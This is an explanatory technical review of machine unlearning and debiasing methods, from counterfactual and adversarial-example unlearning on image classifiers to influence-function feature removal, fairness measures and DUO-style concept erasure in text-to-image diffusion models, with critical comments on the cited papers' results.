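After one class was removed from CIFAR-10 with CaMU, the model had 0% accuracy on that class and 87.2% on new images of the others, compared with 87.0% for a retrained model. CaMU took 42 seconds and retraining took 764. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining classes was 56.5% with CaMU and 61.1% with retraining. Shen and colleagues' table gives a higher figure, 59.5%, for Bad Teacher on CIFAR-100, although they write that CaMU kept the highest accuracy on all four image datasets. Bad Teacher still recognized 22% of the images in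 the forgotten class.

The results are weaker for random deletion. After a tenth of CIFAR-100 was deleted, the retrained model classified 66.8% of the retained images and 55.4% of the deleted ones correctly. CaMU scored 62.8% and 60.9%, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. (The retrained model trained for twice as many rounds as the original, which may explain part of its larger gap.)

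Some of the rival methods also did suspiciously badly. SCRUB kept only 32.9% accuracy on the other classes of CIFAR-10. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) reports 91.1% for SCRUB on the same dataset with the same type of network. Its models were trained differently, but the 58-point gap suggests that Shen and colleagues used poor settings for SCRUB.

In the ablation, leaving out the counterfactuals raised accuracy on a forgotten class of handwritten digits from 0% to 76.7%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without them was only 4.2%, so further training on retained images was enough to remove most of the forgotten class. But the ablation removes the noisy image and the random label together, so it can't show whether the image adds anything to the label, or whether a noisy copy of the rabbit itself would have worked better.

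### What random labels leave behind

A model retrained without automobiles classifies most of them as trucks. To test whether unlearning reproduces this, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize trucks from the model's "truck" score alone. With retrained models, this classifier labeled 90% of automobiles as trucks, compared with only 35% after unlearning with random labels and 10% after SCRUB. They didn't test CaMU, which also uses random labels.

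Their own method needs no substitute image. It takes the original model's probabilities p(y|x) for a forgotten image, sets the forgotten class to zero, and shifts the rest toward similar classes:

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(β s_y),

where s_y measures how similar class y is to the forgotten one and β sets the strength of the shift. Suppose the model gives an automobile photograph 90% for "automobile" and 5% each for "truck" and "frog". Removing the first leaves the other two equal. If the truck's similarity score is 0.2 higher and β is 10, the new targets are about 88% and 12%.

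After training on such targets, the model had 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 94.3% on the others, compared with 94.8% for a retrained model, and the small classifier classified 84% of automobiles as trucks. Similarity scores shared by the whole class matched retraining better than separate scores for each image. This suggests that a counterfactual for every image may be unnecessary, at least where a class has one obvious neighbor. However, the test favors this method because the two were designed together. A stronger membership attack could still distinguish this model from a retrained one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

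Random labels may also hide a class without removing it. In one experiment in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), a vision transformer, a common type of image network, had to forget one class of Tiny-ImageNet. Its accuracy on that class fell to 7%, but a linear classifier trained on its internal features still recognized 83% of the images. The network had previously trained on ImageNet, which contains the same classes, so its features might have passed this test even without the later training on Tiny-ImageNet. CaMU does act on the representations through L₁, but whether that prevents recovery is an open question.

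### Changing the retained images and keeping their labels

Choi and Na (2025), in *Distribution-Level Feature Distancing for Machine Unlearning*, use "correlation collapse" to mean a weakening of the link between an image's features and its correct label. They study face classifiers that must forget certain people but still predict age, emotion or gender. Hair length, for example, helps both to identify a person and to predict gender, so training the model to make mistakes on one person's photographs can damage its predictions for everyone.

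Gradient ascent cut a gender classifier's accuracy on new faces from 90% to 17%, far worse than guessing. Swapping the model's two answers would have given 83% accuracy, so its features still separated the two groups, but it assigned them the wrong labels.

Choi and Na's method, DLFD, avoids wrong labels altogether. It takes retained faces, alters their pixels so that their representations move away from those of the forgotten people, and trains the model on the altered faces with their true labels. Each step changes a face x by

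x ← x + α · sign( ∇ₓ( D − λ · CE ) ),

where α is the step size and CE is the classification loss for the true label. D is the optimal transport distance between the two sets of representations, meaning the lowest total cost of moving one set onto the other. The weight λ grows during training, so the early steps favor separation and the later ones favor keeping the label. When a membership attack shows enough forgetting, the algorithm switches to ordinary training on unaltered faces.

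These substitutes preserve the part of the meaning that the task needs, as measured by the model's own CE. No person checks whether an altered face still looks the same age.

On age prediction, the original model had 63.3% accuracy on new faces, the retrained model 60.5% and DLFD 61.7%. The membership attack's accuracy differed from random guessing by 9.6 percentage points for the original model, 3.8 for the retrained model and 1.9 for DLFD. On emotion prediction, DLFD reduced accuracy from 75.4% to 66.1%, below the retrained model's 69.0%, so it doesn't always prevent collateral damage.

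Choi and Na rank methods by a score that averages accuracy with resistance to the attack. On age, DLFD scores 0.770 and the retrained model 0.726. The retrained model is the standard for correct forgetting, so a score that can rank another method above it doesn't measure closeness to that standard. DLFD also uses a membership attack during training to decide when to stop, an advantage the other methods lacked.

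The ablation gives some support for keeping the labels. Separating the representations alone scored 0.702 on age, and adding the classification loss raised this to 0.754, though the combined score doesn't show whether accuracy or forgetting improved. Choi and Na acknowledge that DLFD still has difficulty when the retained and forgotten features overlap heavily. Correlation collapse should also be worst in those cases.

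### Synthetic images without access to the originals

A company that has already deleted a customer's photographs can't make altered copies of them. In *Synthetic Forgetting Without Access*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that they have no images from the forgotten class and only 5% to 20% of the other images. Their method, GFOES, keeps the forgotten label and generates new images for it.

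A generator network turns random noise into images, which the method labels "rabbit". The original model should find this label very wrong for them, which means a high loss, L_max. A model that trains on them briefly should still do well on the retained classes, which means a low loss, L_min. The generator minimizes

λ / L_max + (1 − λ) L_min.

The first term flattens out as L_max grows, so making the images more wrong does little to improve the generator's objective. The classifier then trains on the synthetic and retained images at a high learning rate, and then on the retained images alone at a lower rate. It learns to associate "rabbit" with images made to be unlike rabbits.

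With 5% of CIFAR-10 available, GFOES cut accuracy on one class from 85.8% to 0%, while accuracy on the others fell from 90.2% to 86.4%. UNSIR, an older method that trains on noise designed to cause errors, also reached 0% on that class and kept 84.0% on the others. On CIFAR-10, GFOES took 620 seconds and UNSIR took 27 seconds.

The ablation shows how much depends on the learning rate. These are the results for one class of CIFAR-10 with 10% of the retained data:

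| Training images | Learning rate | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic and retained | High, then low | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Retained only | High, then low | 11.3% | 77.2% |
| Synthetic and retained | Low throughout | 33.2% | 88.2% |
| Retained only | Low throughout | 38.7% | 88.8% |

Using retained images alone removed most of the class at the high rate, and adding the synthetic images made little difference at the low rate. The synthetic images mainly help finish the forgetting while protecting the other classes. This ablation doesn't show whether the images need to be designed by the generator, because Song and colleagues didn't test ordinary noise labeled "rabbit" in it.

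They also plot the model's internal representations, in which the forgotten class is scattered, and treat this as a sign of thorough forgetting. But in the equivalent plot in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, a retrained model's representations of automobiles merge with those of trucks, so scattering may remove the class but doesn't reproduce the effect of retraining.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person sees the same picture but the model predicts a different class. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) uses such images to make a model forget individual training images. For each image to be forgotten, it searches within a small distance for an adversarial example, doubling the distance until it finds one. It then trains the model on the retained images, the images to be forgotten with their true labels, and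 the adversarial examples with the wrong labels the model already gives them.

An image of an automobile keeps its label, while an almost identical image is labeled a truck. To fit both, the model has to move its decision boundary between them, which lowers its confidence on the original. A retrained model is also less confident on images it was not trained on.

After a random tenth of CIFAR-10 was deleted, AMUN had 93.5% accuracy on new images, compared with 94.3% for retraining. A strong membership attack on AMUN scored 0.502, where 0.5 is guessing. Random labels also did fairly well, with 92.2% accuracy and an attack score of 0.513. The difference was larger when the methods had only the forgotten images to work with. AMUN kept 91.7% accuracy with an attack score of 0.522. Random labels left accuracy unchanged, but the attack scored 0.619. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 5%.

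### Why the scores can't be ranked

CaMU, GFOES and AMUN all have results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but even these are hard to compare:

| Experiment | Method, retain accuracy | Method, forget accuracy | Retrained, retain accuracy | Retrained, forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMU, one class | 87.2% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| GFOES, one class | 86.4% | 0% | 47.2% | 0% |
| CaMU, random tenth | 82.2% | 81.6% | 84.3% | 79.9% |
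| AMUN, random tenth | 99.6% | 95.5% | 100% | 94.5% |

AMUN's higher retain accuracy mostly reflects longer training, since its models trained for 200 rounds and CaMU's retrained model for 40. The retrained model in the GFOES comparison saw only 5% of the data, so beating it by 39 points is little evidence of how well a method forgets. Song and colleagues also substituted random noise for the forgotten images in the rival methods that need them. Their six forget accuracies for gradient ascent on CIFAR-100 are identical to those on a clothing-image dataset, which looks like a copying error. UNSIR is the most useful comparison left. DLFD's experiments use faces, so they don't fit in the table.

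Deleting individual records and removing a whole class also call for different outcomes. A model treated with AMUN still classifies 95% of the forgotten images correctly, which is appropriate after deleting records but makes the method useless for removing a class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, therefore uses AMUN for random images and the reweighted probabilities for whole classes.

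### Closeness or agreement with the model?

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested what matters about an adversarial example by replacing it with four alternatives:

- the original image with the adversarial example's label
- the original image with some other wrong label
- the adversarial image with some other wrong label
- the original image plus random noise of the same size, with the adversarial example's label.

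All four reduced accuracy on new images more than the adversarial images did, especially without retained data. The noisy images were just as close to the originals as the adversarial ones, so closeness alone doesn't protect the model. The researchers' explanation is that the original model already gives the adversarial image its wrong label, so training on that pair doesn't contradict what the model has learned. Adversarial examples made for another ResNet-18 also worked less well. When the model had to forget half the data without access to the rest, they reduced accuracy on new images from 89.4% to 83.6%.

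Closeness seems to matter more for forgetting than for accuracy. A weaker search method found adversarial examples farther from the originals. When these were used to forget a random tenth of the training data without access to the retained data, accuracy on new images rose slightly, from 91.7% to 92.1%, but the membership attack's score also rose, from 0.522 to 0.566.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also prove a bound for forgetting one image with a single training step:

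‖θ′ − θᵤ‖² ≤ ‖θ₀ − θᵤ‖² + (2/β)(Lδ − C).

The weights are θ₀ before the step, θ′ after it and θᵤ in a retrained model. δ is the distance to the adversarial example, L limits how fast the loss can change with the image, and β here limits how fast the gradient can change with the weights. C combines several losses, including those of the retrained model. A smaller δ lowers the bound, but the step is guaranteed to bring the weights closer to the retrained ones only if C exceeds Lδ, and checking that requires retraining. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

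Boundary Shrink, from *Boundary Unlearning*, essentially uses the first alternative in the list, the original image with the adversarial label. (Chen, Wang and colleagues list this method as "Boundary Shift".) It did badly at deleting records in the AMUN experiments. After half the data was deleted, its accuracy on new images was 50%, compared with 92% for AMUN. The method for forgetting rabbits also trains on the original image with its counterfactual's output. Like Boundary Shrink, it suits removing a whole class better than deleting records.

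## Removing gender and other attributes by altering the training records

The method for forgetting rabbits deleted some women's records from the Adult and German credit tables, but it didn't try to remove sex as a feature. Counterfactual records for removing a feature are easier to make than counterfactual images, since an engineer only has to change one cell. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) keep all the rows, change the unwanted entries, and calculate what the model's weights would have been if it had trained on the changed rows.

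SISA is little use for this. If it splits the training data into 20 parts, changes to 150 randomly placed records will almost certainly affect every part, so it would have to retrain the model for each one.

### From an altered record to new weights

The calculation relies on influence functions, which estimate how much a fitted model depends on a single data point. Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimize the total loss L(θ). Let z be one record and z′ its altered copy, and write ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on one record. Now shift a small amount of weight, ε, from the original record to the altered one, so that the new total is

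L(θ) + ε ℓ(z′, θ) − ε ℓ(z, θ).

With ε at zero this is the original training problem, and with ε at one the altered record has fully replaced the original. At the new minimum θ_ε the gradient must be zero:

∇L(θ_ε) + ε ( ∇ℓ(z′, θ_ε) − ∇ℓ(z, θ_ε) ) = 0.

If ε is small, θ_ε lies close to θ*, where the gradient of L is zero. The first term is then approximately H(θ_ε − θ*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*. Evaluating the other two gradients at θ* as well and solving for θ_ε gives

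θ_ε ≈ θ* − ε H⁻¹ ( ∇ℓ(z′, θ*) − ∇ℓ(z, θ*) ).

Setting ε to one and summing over all the altered records produces what Warnecke and colleagues call the second-order update:

θ_new = θ* − H⁻¹ ( Σ ∇ℓ(z′, θ*) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ*) ).

For a large network, H is too big to store or invert, although approximations exist. The first-order update replaces H⁻¹ with a small constant τ. This amounts to a step of ordinary training on the altered records combined with a step of gradient ascent on the originals. Any part of the gradient that the alteration doesn't affect cancels out, which protects the rest of the model better than gradient ascent alone. However, the engineer has to choose τ, which requires some measure of forgetting.

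Suppose the two-weight model's score, 2a + 3b, fits every training record exactly, both features have an average square of 1, and the slope of b on a is 0.5. As before, refitting without b adds three times this slope to the weight on a, raising it from 2 to 3.5. The second-order update derived above raises it to 4 instead. It overshoots because H is still computed from the original records, in which b varies with a. The paper's pseudocode estimates H from the altered records, which gives 3.5, the same as refitting.

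### When the update has a guarantee

Warnecke and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same (ε, δ) form as the formal definition of unlearning. The guarantee compares the updated model with one retrained on the altered records. It requires a penalty on large weights and a twice-differentiable, strictly convex loss, which gives training a single best solution. Logistic regression meets these conditions, but deep networks don't.

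The proof bounds the gradient of the loss on the altered records after the update. This gradient is zero only if the updated model exactly matches the retrained model, and otherwise its size reflects how far off the update is. Random noise in the training objective hides an error of that size from anyone who inspects the weights. For the second-order update, the bound grows with the square of the number of altered records and with the square of the size of the changes. A larger bound requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

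The experiments with this guarantee used logistic regression to classify spam, malware, diabetes and income (the Adult table). The researchers removed personal names from the spam filter's vocabulary, for example, and in Adult they set sex, race and marital status to zero for randomly chosen people. Under strict privacy settings, the second-order update stayed close to retraining in accuracy with up to 60 altered features, while most competing methods fell behind at 20 or fewer. Accuracy still dropped sharply on the spam and malware data as the researchers removed more columns.

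Removing 100 features from the malware classifier took 0.63 seconds with the second-order update and 0.02 seconds with the first-order update, compared with 6.8 seconds for full retraining. These times imply larger speed-ups than the paper's table lists. But because full retraining was also fast, it may be just as practical for models simple enough to have the guarantee.

Setting sex to zero doesn't produce a record of the same person with another sex. The main results show that the updated model resembles one retrained on the altered table, but they include no measure of bias, so they don't establish whether the model treats women and men more equally.

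For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments, without a formal guarantee. One test used a small language model trained on *Alice in Wonderland* with an invented telephone number inserted many times. The researchers replaced the digits with phrases from the book and applied the update. They then measured exposure, which is high when the model ranks the true number above most other numbers of the same length. Exposure fell from between 43 and 109 to almost zero, whereas further training on the corrected text left it between 31 and 57. (By the paper's definition, a five-digit number can't score above 17, so the higher figures are presumably extrapolated.) After training with "under the mouse" as the substitute, the model completed the sentence with different words in the style of the novel, so it hadn't simply learned the replacement.

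For an image classifier trained on swapped labels, the update restored most of the lost accuracy when 2,500 labels were wrong but not when 10,000 were. Warnecke and colleagues expect the method to handle thousands of changes but not millions.

### Correcting bias with a few hundred outside records

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, use the same mathematics to make a model less biased, and they measure whether it worked. Their measure is the average change in the model's prediction when only the protected attribute changes:

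B = (1/n) Σ | P(ŷ | xᵢ, aᵢ) − P(ŷ | xᵢ, a′ᵢ) |.

Here aᵢ is the recorded attribute, a′ᵢ is the alternative, and xᵢ is everything else in the record. If a model gives an applicant a 62% chance of a high income as a man and 55% as a woman, that record contributes 0.07.

An influence function then estimates how much each training record contributes to B. One version of the method makes the model forget the most harmful records, and another replaces them with their counterfactuals. The version that gives the method its name needs no training data. It takes a small outside set of records cᵢ, makes a counterfactual c′ᵢ of each with the same label, and computes

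θ_new = θ + H⁻¹ Σ ( ∇ℓ(cᵢ, θ) − ∇ℓ(c′ᵢ, θ) ).

This is the same second-order update, but the model never trained on these records, so they have no influence to remove, and the update is not unlearning by the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend. The result also depends on the order of the records within each pair. If the set contained every pair in both orders, the terms would cancel and the weights wouldn't change. The set therefore has to start from records that fit the bias, such as high-earning men, and pair them with counterfactuals that go against it, such as high-earning women.

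The tests covered the Adult table, colored digits, and portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the digits test, 99% of the training images of each digit had the same color. These are the results beside one strong rival for each task:

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Counterfactual bias | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (bias: gender) | Original | 85.4% | 0.0195 | – |
| Income (bias: gender) | SenSeI | 83.9% | 0.0016 | 692 s |
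| Income (bias: gender) | Fast Model Debias | 81.9% | 0.0005 | 2.5 s |
| Digits (bias: color) | Original | 51.3% | 0.493 | – |
| Digits (bias: color) | Rebias | 80.4% | 0.230 | 1,658 s |
| Digits (bias: color) | Fast Model Debias | 80.0% | 0.204 | 48 s |
| Blond hair (bias: gender) | Original | 94.9% | 0.421 | – |
| Blond hair (bias: gender) | DRO | 92.9% | 0.321 | 28,860 s |
| Blond hair (bias: gender) | Fast Model Debias | 93.4% | 0.072 | 191 s |

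The speed is impressive, and accuracy for the worst-served group on the blond-hair task rose from 47% to 87%. The case is weaker on Adult. The text claims the best accuracy among the debiasing methods, but four of the seven rivals were more accurate on gender. The original bias was also small, since changing the recorded gender moved the prediction by only about two percentage points on average.

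An ablation with colored digits suggests that the counterfactual pairs help more in finding the harmful records than in correcting their effect. Forgetting those records raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7%, and replacing them with counterfactuals raised it to 91.2%. Using outside pairs gave 90.4%, but took 0.06 seconds instead of almost 40.

The gender in a photograph can't be changed by editing one cell, so for CelebA, Chen and colleagues matched each portrait with one of a person of the opposite gender who had the same hair label and shared as many other attributes as possible. They concede that these pairs aren't strict counterfactuals.

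### A second test on images

*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) compared Fast Model Debias with several unlearning methods on image classifiers, with mixed results. One task was to stop a classifier of 200 bird species from relying on how far away the bird was. Fast Model Debias reduced the gap in predictions between near and distant birds by 94.9%, about as much as retraining (94.5%). It also lowered accuracy on new images from 78.7% to 65.1%, though retraining lowered it to 63.0%.

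In the other task, half the bird photographs in CIFAR-10 had a red patch in one corner. Retraining without these images reduced the gap by 83%, but Fast Model Debias increased it by 35%. Aylapuram and colleagues attribute the increase to one-sided counterfactuals, made only by masking the patch. A model trained only on copies without the patch can learn to treat its absence as a clue to the class. They recommend using counterfactuals that both add and remove the feature.

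These experiments replicate the method only loosely. In the patch test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on masked images instead of applying the one-step update, and in the bird test they rebalanced the distances without making pairs. They left the method out of their CelebA test because they saw no simple way to make counterfactual faces.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Too Much*, object that the update of Warnecke and colleagues rests on strong assumptions and mainly suits tables. Their alternative for images trains a "remover" network to mask the unwanted feature. An adversary tries to detect the feature in the masked image, while the original classifier must still be able to do its task with it. The classifier then trains on the masked images. This avoids having to build a counterfactual by hand, but it still requires labels for the feature. (A variant without labels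 tries to separate visual patterns inside the classifier.)

### Swapping words in sentences

In text, the equivalent of changing a table cell is swapping the gendered words in a sentence. Training on both the original and swapped versions is called counterfactual data augmentation. If "she is a nurse" always appears alongside "he is a nurse", linking the job to one pronoun doesn't improve the model's predictions. But swapping pronouns leaves in place other cues, such as first names, and mechanical swaps can produce nonsense such as "he gave birth".

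Chen and colleagues used this technique as a baseline in testing two early language models, BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). The score is the percentage of cases in which a model rates a stereotypical association as more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. For their own method, they used existing pairs of more and less stereotyped sentences as the outside set.

| Model and topic | Original | Swapped sentences | Fast Model Debias |
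|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 60.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 |
| BERT, race | 57.0 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| BERT, religion | 59.7 | 58.4 | 57.9 |
| GPT-2, gender | 62.7 | 64.0 | 60.4 |
| GPT-2, race | 58.9 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| GPT-2, religion | 63.3 | 63.6 | 58.4 |

Swapping helped in four of the six cases, but never by more than 1.6 points, and it made GPT-2 more stereotyped about gender. Fast Model Debias achieved larger reductions on gender and religion but made both models slightly worse on race. In improving GPT-2 on religion, it also made the model choose a meaningful continuation over a meaningless one less often (86% of the time, down from 91%). The two scores of 60.4 for GPT-2 are identical to the second decimal place, so one of them may be a copying error. Both models are far smaller than current ones, so the effects may differ in size on current models.

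### What remains in the other columns

The main objection to all these methods is that changing one column leaves its proxies in place, meaning other features that carry the same information. The usual example is an experimental Amazon hiring tool that favored men because it had learned from mostly male applicants. In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer (2025) describe how removing explicit gender markers from such a model failed because proxies such as attendance at a women's college remained.

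Retraining without an attribute can strengthen a proxy for it. In the two-weight example, removing b raised the weight on a from 2 to 3.5. If b is gender and a is a hobby more common among men, the retrained model relies on the hobby more than the original did. Warnecke and colleagues' update is meant to reproduce the retrained model, so a more accurate update comes closer to reproducing this greater reliance on the hobby.

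The measure in Fast Model Debias can't detect proxies in a table, because it changes only the recorded gender. For example, after a logistic regression on Adult was corrected, changing the recorded attribute moved its predictions by an average of only 0.0019 for gender and 0.0006 for race, so the model had almost stopped using those two columns. But its predictions still differed by group. A measure of unequal outcomes between the groups, on which zero means equality, was still 0.14 for gender and 0.42 for race.

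### Penalizing whatever the output reveals

Xu and Strohmer respond to this by changing the goal. They count a feature Z as forgotten if nobody can infer anything about it from the model's output Ŷ beyond what they knew already. The amount an observer could learn is the mutual information

I(Ŷ; Z) = Σ_z p(z) · KL( P(Ŷ | Z = z), P(Ŷ) ),

which averages how far each group's predictions depart from those for everyone. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, in equal numbers. The mutual information is then about 0.03 bits, and an observer who sees only the decision can guess the applicant's gender correctly 60% of the time. It makes no difference whether the information reached the output through the gender column, a college or a hobby.

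Training minimizes

(1 − λ) · C(Y; Ŷ) + λ · I(Ŷ; Z),

where C is the ordinary prediction loss and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for independence. Without C, a model could satisfy the penalty by giving everyone the same answer. The algorithm can start from a trained model, but it then goes through the dataset repeatedly, so it lacks the speed of a one-step update.

Xu and Strohmer tested their method on Adult, COMPAS (repeat offending), a bank's marketing data and CelebA. They measured the gap between groups in the average predicted probability of the positive outcome. On Adult and COMPAS, their method had the best trade-off between this gap and accuracy. On the other two datasets, it did slightly worse than a method that adjusts a finished model's scores to a common distribution. They also compared it with a model trained without the sensitive column, which is the right baseline for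 the objection about proxies.

Mutual information is an average over groups, so a low value can hide a large difference for a small group. Under Xu and Strohmer's bound, mutual information of 0.001 keeps the predictions for a group within about 3 percentage points of the overall rate if the group is half the population, but allows a difference of 22 points if it is 1%. A model could also make its predictions independent of group membership by approving weak applicants from one group and rejecting strong ones from another.

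For certain measures of usefulness, Xu and Strohmer derive a solution that alters the data. It moves each group's records onto a shared distribution, the Wasserstein barycenter, which has the smallest average squared distance from the groups' distributions. For example, if income is the only feature, the two groups are the same size, and the 90th percentile is $90,000 for men and $70,000 for women, then a man or woman at that percentile receives the value $80,000. In effect, the method treats a man and a woman at the same rank in their own groups as counterfactuals of each other. This also removes proxies for gender, but the method requires knowing each person's gender when the model is in use.

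### Testing for indirect influence

*Causal Fuzzing for Verifying Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) introduces a test for whether a removed feature still influences a model through other features. In the paper's example, a bank's loan model gives Alice a 62% chance of approval and Bob 39%, although they have the same income, credit score and loan request. After the bank removes zip codes from the model, SHAP, a common measure of how much each input contributes to a prediction, assigns zip code zero importance. Bob's chance is still 39% because the model also uses the median income of his neighborhood.

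The test needs access only to the model's predictions, but it also requires a causal graph of the features. For each record, it works as follows:

1. Copy the record and give the target feature a new value.
2. Go through the features that depend on it, in causal order, and use small regression models to predict how each would change.
3. Run the model on both records and add the difference in output to a total.

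Repeating the test without the second step gives the direct influence, and subtracting that from the total gives the indirect influence. A faster version called CAFÉ estimates the same effects from averages over existing data. On the Adult dataset, it took about 0.03 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the full procedure.

In simulated health data, smoking affected heart disease risk only by raising blood pressure and body mass. Mazhar and Galhotra trained a model without the smoking column to simulate perfect removal of its direct effect. CAFÉ correctly ranked smoking as the most influential feature, while SHAP and the other standard measures ranked it last. In a second simulated dataset, gender had almost no direct influence on predicted job performance but a substantial indirect one through education and experience. The study didn't run any unlearning algorithm, so it shows what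 CAFÉ can detect but not how well existing unlearning methods perform on it.

The procedure has a weakness in its third step, which adds positive and negative differences together. If a model favors men and the data contain equal numbers of men and women, switching everyone's gender produces gains and losses that can cancel. The measure in Fast Model Debias avoids this by ignoring the sign. The results also depend on the graph, since removing a quarter of its arrows changed the feature rankings by at most 5% and removing half changed them by up to 17%.

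Causal fuzzing and mutual information can give different results for the same model. If race and neighborhood are correlated because of past housing policy, a causal graph may have no arrow between them. Changing a person's race then leaves their neighborhood unchanged, so the fuzzing test detects no indirect influence, but the mutual information penalty still counts the correlation.

The heart disease model fails the test even though it was trained without the smoking column, which is the kind of retraining that most work on unlearning treats as correct. To pass, it would have to disregard any part of a patient's high blood pressure that smoking had caused, which would make its risk estimates less accurate for smokers.

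## Pairs of images that teach an image generator what to stop drawing

An engineer can change a person's sex in a table by editing one cell, but can't remove nudity from a picture that way, because the pixels that show it also show a person, a room and a style of photography. One solution is to have the image generator make both pictures in the pair. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*. The method is usually called DUO, and several groups extended it in 2026.

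### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, the engineer takes an image x₀, picks a time t between 0 and T, and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε.

The number α_t falls from about 1 at the start to almost 0 at time T, when almost only noise remains. A network receives x_t, the time and a caption, and learns to predict the noise by minimizing the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖². To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, typically over at least 50 steps. The early steps determine the layout, and the later ones add detail.

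Guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt. At each step the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference, often by a factor of 7.5. Replacing the empty prompt with a "negative prompt" moves the picture away from whatever unwanted thing the negative prompt describes.

Many methods for removing a concept, including ESD and UCE, change how the model responds to particular words. Park and colleagues object that synonyms still produce the concept, and that attackers can search for odd strings of text that do the same, so they train on images instead. But a single unwanted image doesn't show which part of it to unlearn. A model that unlearns a picture of a nude figure in a forest may also get worse at drawing people and forests. The two-weight model had the same problem when the engineer had only one input.

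### Making a matching pair

Park and colleagues make each pair with SDEdit, an existing method for editing images:

1. Generate an image from a prompt for nudity.
2. Add noise to it, up to t = 0.75T.
3. Denoise it again with a prompt for a dressed person, using the original prompt as the negative one.

A nudity detector then checks both pictures, and the researchers regenerate an image if the detector finds no nudity in the unwanted one or finds nudity in the safe one.

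SDEdit skips the earliest steps, which settle the pose, the camera angle and the background. At 0.75T, a faint trace of the original layout survives under the noise, and the model builds the new picture on it. Swapping one word in the prompt and generating a second picture from scratch would be simpler, but the new prompt would then influence the early steps too. The two pictures could differ in pose, camera angle and background, and the model would be trained to forget every difference.

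Park and colleagues report that swapping words often changed unrelated parts of the picture, but they support this only with example images. They didn't train a model on word-swapped pairs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Training on the pair

Preference optimization needs the model's probability for each image, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model because it depends on every path by which denoising could have reached that image. An earlier adaptation called Diffusion-DPO uses the noise-prediction error instead, since a model usually denoises an image better if it considers that image likely. Write x⁺ for the safe image, x⁻ for the unwanted one, and ε₀ for the frozen original model's prediction. The change in error on an image is

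Δ(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖² − ‖ε − ε₀(x_t)‖²,

and the loss for a pair is

L = −log σ( −β ( Δ(x⁺) − Δ(x⁻) ) ).

(The DUO paper prints a plus sign inside Δ(x⁻), but its own explanation uses a minus.)

The loss falls if the model gets better at denoising the safe image or worse at denoising the unwanted one. Training on the pair protects the model's ability to draw what the two images share. If both show a forest, for example, getting worse at forests would raise both errors by about the same amount, so it would not lower the loss.

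The constant β controls how far the edit goes. Suppose training leaves the error on the safe image unchanged and raises the error on the unwanted one by 0.01. With β at 500, the loss is then only about 0.007, so further training changes the weights little. With β at 100, the loss is still 0.31, so training continues to change them. A smaller β therefore removes more of the concept but also does more collateral damage.

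As with language models, the loss can fall even if the model gets worse at generating both images in a pair. To counter this, Park and colleagues penalize any change in the model's prediction on pure noise. They apply the penalty only at time T, when no trace of the unwanted image remains, so that it doesn't preserve the model's ability to draw that image. Without the penalty, edits with a small β made ordinary pictures unrecognizable.

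The training changes only a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the weights. The adapter leaves out the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network, so that the edit depends less on the prompt's wording.

### How well DUO works

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector found no nudity in nearly 90% of images under each of the main attacks. One of these, Ring-A-Bell, searches for prompts that the model represents much like the unwanted concept. Another, Concept Inversion, uses access to the weights to learn an artificial word for that concept. Against Concept Inversion, the edited model produced completely corrupted images. These count as successful defenses because the measure only checks that nudity is absent, not that the model draws a dressed person instead.

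Image quality hardly changed. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. It was 13.52 for the original model, 13.65 for DUO with β at 500, and 14.07 for ESD. The paper's score for how well images match their prompts falls from 30.95 to 19.88 with β at 500, but this is probably a misprint, since the stronger edit with β at 250 scored 30.84. On Stable Diffusion 3, a later model with a different architecture, FID didn't worsen.

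Violence was harder to remove, so Park and colleagues had to train separate adapters for blood, suffering, guns and horror and then merge them. Lowering β from 1,000 to 500 raised FID from 13.37 to 18.28. They also expect some damage to harmless concepts that look very similar to the unwanted one. Later work derives a limit for this problem of overlap.

Using more than about 64 pairs brought little further improvement. The experiments don't include training on the unwanted images alone, so it's unclear how much of the result comes from the pairs and how much from the rest of the method.

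### PAIR: better editors, captions and a chosen starting point

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, test their pairs more thoroughly. Their method, PAIR, replaces SDEdit with image editors that follow written instructions to, for example, dress the person or remove an object. From 1,100 generated images, they discard 27 that don't show the concept and keep the 1,000 pairs whose two images are most alike in structure. Each image also has a caption.

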